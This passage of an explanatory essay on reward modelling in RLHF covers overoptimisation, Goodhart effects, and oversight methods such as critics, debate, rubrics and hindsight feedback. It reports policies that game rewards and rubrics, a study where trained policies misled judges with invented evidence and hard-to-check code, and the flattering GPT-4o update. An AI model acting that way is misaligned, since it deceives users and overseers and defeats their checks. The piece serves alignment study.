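Other ways of calculating the unavoidable share gave results from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the supposed minimum, which suggests a problem with the estimate or the test. The main difficulty is that GoEmotions has only 3.4 judges per text on average. When opinion splits 60 to 40, three judges still all agree 28% of the time, which makes an ambiguous text look clear. Careless labels, by contrast, create apparent disagreement about texts that are clear.

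Even a well-measured limit depends on what the model is tested against. A model that always answers "joy" for the comment above will disagree with a randomly chosen person 40% of the time, but it will always match the majority of a large crowd. If the test is to predict how these people's labels divide, a model that predicts the 60–40 split can't do any better on that comment. But if the target is what the writer felt, a model with more information about the writer could do better than any reader of the text.

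When judges disagree about values, the loss comes from using one score for everyone. If 60% prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, better data can't produce a single ranking that gives both groups what they want. Developers can set a definite target by openly choosing a standard. Jafari and colleagues suggest this for tools with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, where developers could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach fits the service. A reward model could then be right or wrong by that standard, and might even apply it more consistently than the psychiatrists who hold it. This doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant, because its developers can't know whether the next user will be casually curious or in danger.

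## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

A reward model can score almost every output accurately and still train a bad policy. Training makes the highest-scoring outputs more common, and these include the ones the reward model overrates most.

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 has a quirk that makes the reward model score it far too high. A developer who checks 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of seeing none of these. A policy that generates 10,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of generating at least one. If it does, the output it keeps will have the quirk.

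Raising the score cutoff can lower the average quality of the selected outputs, even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores unusually good and unusually bad outputs exactly right, but its scores for middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because about 97% of them are middling outputs with large positive errors.

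Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. The earlier calculation for choosing among 16 answers showed no fall in quality because it assumed that scores track quality equally well at every level.

### Errors of the reward model and errors of the judge

Overoptimisation can exploit two of the three gaps introduced earlier. The first is between the reward model and the judge. If the reward model gives higher scores to friendly openings, a policy might learn to start every answer with six compliments. Any judge would find this absurd, so training the reward model on new comparisons that include such answers would lower their scores.

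The second gap is between the judge's assessment and the target quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More comparisons from the same judges would not have corrected this, because the judges thought the hand was succeeding.

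### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured the first gap. Human judges would have had to provide a huge number of ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one. In their experiments, "true reward" means the large model's score.

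They used KL divergence to track how far the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. If every output the new policy writes is 20 times more likely than before, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

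With d as the square root of KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed two simple laws:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d.

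Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling (both values are invented), with the gain measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

For reinforcement learning with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.24, which are also invented, the true reward would peak at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gain is 1.08. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did before the true reward peaked. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

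Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The reinforcement learning law probably fails when the policy has moved very little from its starting point, because the slope it implies becomes infinitely steep as that movement approaches zero.

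One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the large model scored −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and among 30,000 answers the small model picked one about a pothole. The large model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge. The large model, which stood in for the human judges, therefore also scored a wrong answer above the right one, and a reward model that copied it perfectly would have done the same.

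#### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could gain more before its true reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between reward model score and true reward was also almost the same.

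Gao and colleagues think true reward eventually falls mainly because the policy's outputs move outside the range of the training comparisons, where learned patterns may no longer hold, as in the earlier example of the under-salted soups. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score were quality plus independent noise with the same bell-shaped spread, half of any rise in the score would be a real rise in quality, however high the score went.

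The large model is an imperfect substitute for people. The large and small models were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared more errors than a reward model shares with a person. The large model also labelled every pair without random mistakes.

The reinforcement learning law also seems to apply to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's outputs. A different curve based on d fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that this rate rises and then falls than that the exact formula is right. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

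### How much more data helps

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They replaced the judges with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its labels, and used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt.

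They also prove a limit on the gain in an idealised version of the problem:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two bracketed terms sets the limit. A policy that has barely changed can't have improved much. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

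The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of less than 40% for a thousand times as much data.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. This curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were accurate, and about 95 to 96% when random noise had flipped a third of them. A curve based on log M alone fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels. Under either curve, returns diminish steeply. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers who let it grow faster risk overoptimisation.

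The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, but a reward model is meant to score such responses. The experiments make the result more believable, but they involved no human judges, and Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses instead of training a policy.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

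To keep a policy from moving too far from the initial model, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but still much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

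Suppose the chance that an output from the original policy scores above t is 1/t². One output in a million then scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 2,000. If the optimised policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original, its average score is about 20 higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08, because it behaves the same way the other 99% of the time.

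The policy can reduce the penalty further by using rarer outputs. One output in a trillion scores above a million, and these outputs average two million. If the policy writes one of them in every 100,000 answers, the average score also rises by 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

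If the enormous scores are errors, the average score looks excellent even though users see almost the same answers as before, with an occasional bad one. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tests for heavy tails in two openly available reward models found mostly bell-shaped scores. A separate search looked for unusual text that would score highly. If a policy produced the best text from that search in 1% of its outputs, its average score from one of the models would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible text.

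Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good policy, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. But true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors depended on quality, so the outputs with the largest errors also tended to be worse. The example with middling outputs shows how this can happen even when all the distributions are bell curves.

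A developer can rule out enormous scores by capping the reward, but a cap can create other errors. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once the loss had passed the cap.

### Correcting the reward model

Another remedy is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and give an output a high score only if all of them do. If each of four models has an independent 5% chance of overrating an output, all four overrate it about 6 times in a million, but if they all learned the same mistake from the same comparisons, the chance that all four overrate it is still 5%. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similar cautious methods reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who ran one of these studies, write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate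 reward hacking".

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which could repeat the same rally forever, showed what can happen without them. Gao and colleagues use their law to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

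Each doubling of k adds the same amount to the gain. With the invented reinforcement learning values above, and d at its original peak, two stages would raise the gain from 1.08 to about 1.82, and four to about 2.57. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues present as a simplification.

Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) were less encouraging. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimisation. A large reward model again stood in for people, so the remaining overoptimisation reflects only the first gap.

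#### A reward for sounding human

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) encountered the first gap in *Echo-N1*, while training an AI companion to talk more like a person. They trained a reward model to tell whether a person or a language model had written a message. Every label could be correct, because they knew who had written each message.

When trained on messages without the preceding conversation, this reward model learned mostly about style. The resulting replies seemed "humanlike" but didn't make sense in the conversation. Anyone reading the conversation could have noticed this, but the reward model hadn't been trained to assess whether a reply fitted its context.

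Zhang and colleagues added full conversations between people to the training data and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a language model. They also swapped the last user message between pairs of conversations, so that the replies no longer fitted. These changes meant the reward model had to use meaning as well as style. They report that this made it more robust, but they describe the original failure only briefly and don't report how common it was.

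They also compare reward models that write out an assessment with ones that only output a number, and report different effects on stability and generalisation. Writing out an assessment could help a reward model detect replies that make no sense. It would probably help less with mistakes that the judges also make, because the model would still learn from their choices.

### When judges approve of wrong answers

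Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the second gap with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with hidden correct answers so they could measure both which answers the judges approved and which were correct.

In the first task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a policy wrote a program. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. All of them earned more for correct verdicts.

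For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained policies on two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing its two simplest tests. This imitated their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

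| | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the judges' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have been for programs that didn't work. In the first row, judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

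The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original policy's passed 58.3%, yet only the original policy's program failed the judge's tests. On the reading task, the trained policy's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory.

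The judges' verdicts were not used to train these policies, so the judges' approval of wrong outputs suggests that the policies had learned to produce outputs that convince people, not only ones that the reward model scores highly. A new reward model fitted to those verdicts would have rewarded many of the same wrong outputs. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

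#### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

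In their blog post, they object to how Wen and colleagues trained the policies, but say they aren't questioning the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The judges did approve more wrong outputs, so the experiment still suggests that people can miss errors in outputs optimised for a flawed reward. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how large the effect would be.

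### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

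OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

This illustrates the second gap more clearly than the first. The users in the trial liked the responses, so a reward model that predicted their approval would have been correct. But OpenAI wanted something else, and its published guidelines explicitly discourage flattery. More thumbs-up from similar users would have made the case for releasing the update look stronger.

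The case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up reward did on its own, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Where improvement stops

When human judges don't share the reward model's errors, developers can look for the peak by saving copies of the policy during training, having judges compare the copies' outputs, and keeping the copy the judges like best. They don't have to find the peak exactly, because the curve is fairly flat near the top. In the numerical example, choosing among 16 candidates gives 90% of the largest possible gain, and choosing among 1,000 still gives 95%.

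This doesn't work for the judges' own errors, because their approval can keep rising after target quality has stopped rising. A developer who used it in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment would have preferred the trained policy, although it was hardly more accurate and judges were worse at spotting its mistakes. Detecting the problem required an answer key. A few testers were uneasy about GPT-4o before the release, but OpenAI didn't reverse its decision to release it until after days of wider use.

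How soon improvement stops probably depends on how good the policy already is. A policy that writes muddled summaries can win approval by writing clearer ones, and judges are right to prefer those. Once it has fixed most of the faults that judges notice, more of any further rise in approval has to come from qualities they misjudge. Gao and colleagues saw something similar with the reward model's errors. Their larger policy had less room for real improvement, but its score overstated its true reward by almost as much as the smaller policy's did.

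## Giving judges help and later evidence

A layperson who misses a wrong dose might catch it if an assistant pointed it out, or a week later if the patient fell ill. Developers have tried to improve feedback in both ways, by helping people while they judge and by waiting for evidence that isn't available yet. Either method can correct errors that judges share, which can't be corrected by collecting more of the same judgements.

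### Assistants that help people judge

In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues suggested training AI assistants to help with judging, a scheme they call recursive reward modelling. It is meant for outputs that defeat an unaided judge because they are very technical, such as machine code, or slow to show their effects, such as a new gene released into an ecosystem. Developers work up to these in steps:

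1. People judge a fairly easy task unaided. Developers fit a reward model to their judgements and use it to train a first assistant.
2. The first assistant helps people judge a harder task, for example by summarising the outputs or checking parts of them. Developers train a second system on the assisted judgements.
3. The second system helps people judge a task that is harder still, and so on.

If the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, an unaided judge would have to read two whole novels to make one comparison. Assistants could instead summarise each plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also judge whether an assistant does them well.

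The scheme assumes that at every step, evaluating is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues accept that this sometimes fails, as when the output is a bare yes or no and judging it is as hard as answering the question. They would also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to assess than to produce. But explanations can mislead. In the disputed reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the policies gave arguments for their answers, and judges approved more of the wrong answers after the policies were trained.

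The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies its plot from another book, training won't discourage the policy from copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions.

They leave open whether errors build up from step to step. If each step preserves 98% of correct judgements and never repairs a wrong one, about 82% are still correct after ten steps (0.98¹⁰) and about half after 34. If each step also corrects 10% of the wrong judgements, 88% are correct after ten steps, and the figure never falls below 83%. If each step corrects half of them, the figure settles at about 96%.

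Real steps would not be this uniform, because the tasks get harder and an assistant can pass on its own habits. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of an assistant prone to flattery that helps train a worse system at the next step. Such errors would also become harder to notice as the chain grew, because people would do less of the evaluation themselves.

### Summarising a book in parts

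Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a simple version of this at OpenAI. Judges would normally have to read a whole book to compare two summaries of it, which would have made each piece of data over 50 times more expensive. The researchers therefore cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Judges checked each summary only against the passage or shorter summaries it was based on.

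To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

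So people can train a system on a task without judging the whole task, but in this case the system did not surpass them. Errors built up, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the summaries combining them, did about as well as models trained on every stage. The last model trained on every stage was noticeably worse than the one before it.

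In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only a short passage and mistakenly wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge who saw only the same passage could easily have accepted this. More judges would not have helped, because they would all have lacked the same context. Working from short passages also makes it hard to keep details that become important only later, as in a mystery novel.

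### Models that point out flaws

Checking a criticism can be easier than thinking of one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used criticisms written by people to train models to criticise summaries. They then asked judges to find flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's criticisms to choose from.

Judges found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to read. When the same model wrote both the summaries and the criticisms, assisted judges found flaws in 78% of the summaries, compared with 54% for unaided judges. Assisted judges also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

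This could simply have meant that judges accepted bad criticisms. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Assisted judges found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided judges. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted judges' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unaided judges. The assistance therefore helped judges find real flaws, although assisted judges still missed more than half of the planted ones.

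The models also seemed to detect flaws that they failed to explain. A model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary was flawed was more useful for choosing among summaries than its written criticisms. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closed as models got larger. A judge who relies on the written criticisms therefore misses some of what the model could contribute.

#### A critic for code

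*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train the critic itself. Contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained a critic, CriticGPT, on its scores. This is close to the first step of recursive reward modelling, but the people judging the critiques had the advantage of already knowing where the bug was.

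CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs planted in Python code than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models they tested, so the results show only that CriticGPT outperformed the people who supplied OpenAI's training data, and don't show that it could outperform the best programmers.

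Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by removing some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints.

The researchers also ran a critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" for ChatGPT's training, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. It still shows that ordinary training data contains errors that people recognise once they are pointed out.

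McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved judgements, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better code. They also point out why it might not. Suppose unaided judges each invent a bug in a random 5% of programs. These mistakes would mostly cancel out when a reward model pools their choices. But if they all use one critic that objects to a harmless but unusual style, they may all mark that style down, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

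#### Does a critic make people more accurate?

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes a more direct test from his time at OpenAI. People had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did better on average with a critic's help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the verdict a resounding "maybe".

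He also describes a way of making the outputs easier to judge. Researchers trained one model to solve school maths problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small third model to tell the two apart. Over several rounds of training, people given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging whether it was right. When they trained a model only to get correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

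Training the model to write clearer solutions made it solve far fewer problems than it probably could have. The training also needed an answer key, so developers could use it directly only on tasks that have one. Leike suggests letting the model work privately first and then write a clear solution, which his team had not tried.

More recent systems often build the critic into the reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many reward models that write an analysis before they give a score. In DeepSeekMath-V2, such a model checks mathematical proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour, and the policy earns reward for fixing the flaws it identifies. These systems produce far more criticism than people could read, but nobody removes the invented flaws from each critique, as the contractors did for CriticGPT.

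### One adviser or two

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one answer and the judge can question the adviser.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about science-fiction stories. The AI systems could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Software confirmed which quotations were genuine. In consultancy, the researchers had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

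| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. This made judges more accurate when the systems debated each other, but less accurate when a single system advised them. RLHF normally resembles the single-adviser case, because the policy is trained to win approval and nobody argues against it. Debate might therefore delay or prevent the point at which higher approval stops meaning higher quality.

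However, a language model that could read the story itself answered correctly 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than the people who judged debates. A judge who trusted its answers would therefore have done better, but debate is meant for cases where the judge has no reason to trust the model.

The verified quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. Many hard-to-specify tasks have no short text that debaters could quote to settle the question.

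#### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models of varying strength as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Where only the debaters could read a source text, debate also beat the judge working alone, but judges who could read the text did better than those who heard a debate. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone on most tasks.

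Consultancy is also easy to beat when half the advisers must defend a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore let the adviser choose its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges were then as easily convinced when the adviser chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.

To see why this is a problem for training, suppose an adviser picks the right answer 80% of the time and the judge approves 90% of its answers, right or wrong. Of the approved answers, 80% are right, exactly as before anyone judged them. The approval contains no information about correctness, and training on it reinforces whatever the adviser already believed. If an opponent's arguments cut approval to 85% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones, 85% of the approved answers would be right. Kenton and colleagues found a change in this direction, since judges in debates were slightly worse when the chosen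 answer was right but much better at rejecting it when it was wrong. (The percentages here are invented.)

Neither experiment used the judges' verdicts to train a policy. The theory behind debate guarantees accurate verdicts only after the debaters have trained on those verdicts, so neither experiment tested its central claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is still in the position of a judge in consultancy. It cites experiments in which many human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

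### Expert rules that a model applies

Experts can also help by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to check, usually with points attached. For the question about taking two medicines together, a pharmacist might give 4 points for the right dose, 3 for naming the interaction, 2 for saying when to seek help and 1 for plain language. A language model checks an answer against each item, and the total becomes the reward.

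The rubric replaces a vague question (is this good advice?) with several narrower ones. It can also correct a shared error, because a grader given the correct dose needs no knowledge of pharmacology. The pharmacist writes the rubric once, and the model can apply it to thousands of answers.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to produce rubrics on a larger scale. A model can derive rubric items from an expert's answer, or from the differences between preferred and rejected responses. Some systems use a program to check items such as a word limit and a model to judge the rest. Baichuan-M2, a medical system, pairs generated rubrics with a simulated patient so it can learn from whole consultations. Its standards still come from people, because they depend on medical records, real conversations and existing criteria.

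A rubric leaves out whatever its author did not think of, and experts often think of different things. For example, the annotators who wrote criteria for business questions came up with different ones. Rubrics also capture poorly how an answer's statements fit together, so an answer could earn every point and still be confusing as a whole.

#### How a policy can game a rubric

Suppose a rubric has ten items worth one point each. One answer covers seven of them accurately. Another mentions all ten and adds three false claims that the rubric doesn't cover. The second answer wins 10 to 7. If the expert adds a one-point item for making no false claims, the second answer still wins 10 to 8. That item would have to be worth more than 3 points to reverse the result, and the grader would have to recognise the false claims.

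Some developers build defences into their training methods. ZeroGUI, a method for training systems to operate software, shows its grader screenshots but withholds the system's claim to have succeeded. It also requires repeated judgements to be unanimous. Rubicon adds safeguards against exploits that keep recurring. AMARIS revises its rubrics during training after analysing earlier outputs. Revision can close loopholes, but if a model rewrites the rubrics, the standard can drift from what the experts meant.

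A rubric can also stop being useful once the policy has learned to satisfy it. In a common training method, an answer earns credit for scoring above the average of several answers to the same question. If eight answers all get full marks, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues describe methods that then return to comparing answers directly. Direct comparisons can separate good answers from excellent ones, but they rely on a judge's overall impression, which the rubric was meant to replace.

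### Feedback after the consequences are known

Judges can also wait to see the results before they decide. Suppose one treatment works for 90% of patients and another for 70%, but most judges prefer the second because it sounds gentler. Adding more judges would only make a majority for the worse treatment more likely, while seeing how patients fared could show the judges that the first works better.

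Now suppose the judges compare two similar patients, one on each treatment, after the results are in. In 27% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.3), only the better treatment works, and in 7% (0.1 × 0.7), only the worse one does. In the other 66%, the results are the same. Of the pairs with a difference, 79% favour the better treatment. Luck still misleads some judges, but hindsight has replaced the error they shared with random error, which fitting a model to many cases can remove.

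The real consequences of advice can take months to appear. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method proposed in 2025, avoids the delay by having a model simulate what would probably follow from the advice. Judges give feedback only after seeing the simulated result. A shopper who learns that the recommended television lacks a feature she needs will probably rate the advice lower than she would have before finding out.

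A simulation can only show consequences that its model can predict. If the model omits a harmful interaction between two medicines, the simulated patient will recover and the judge will approve the advice. Real outcomes can also be incomplete evidence. A patient who recovers slowly may never find out that a different dose would have worked faster, and so have no reason to complain about the advice.

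### Rewards from measured outcomes

Developers can also leave out the judge and reward the result directly, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Yang and colleagues describe systems that earn rewards when a program passes its tests, when software accepts a formal proof, or when a player wins a game. A policy can then earn rewards for a strategy that every judge would have rejected, so it is no longer limited by people's ability to recognise good strategies.

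People still decide what counts as success. A program can pass every test and fail on a case that nobody tested. One method reduces this risk by running programs that pass the visible tests on a second, hidden set of tests and basing the final reward on whether they pass all of those. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

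Outside mathematics, code and games, outcomes are often slow to measure and noisy. Suppose 80% of patients recover with standard advice and 85% with better advice. A study would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If recovery took six months to measure, ten successive rounds of training would take five years. Judges could compare the same advice in an afternoon, though they might all be wrong.

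A quicker measure shortens the wait but may not reflect the outcome developers want. If they reward lower blood pressure after a week instead of survival after five years, the policy might recommend drugs that lower blood pressure without helping people live longer. Similarly, an AI tutor rewarded for exam grades could teach students to pass the exam and little else. Outcome rewards avoid the errors people make when judging individual outputs, but a poorly chosen measure affects them all.

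### Where human feedback ends

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by how much people must keep contributing. They place RLHF across the first two levels because people judge individual outputs and the reward model then reuses their standards. The table extends this scheme to assisted and delayed judgements, which belong at the first level because a person still judges each case.

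| Level | Source of the reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People judge each case or supply its answer | Comparisons, with or without a critic, a debate or hindsight |
| L1 | A reusable scorer applies people's standards | Reward models, rubrics |
| L2 | Outcomes, existing reference answers, or the model's own confidence or agreement | Program tests, games, majority votes |
| L3 | As at L2, but the system also generates or selects its tasks | Systems that set themselves problems |
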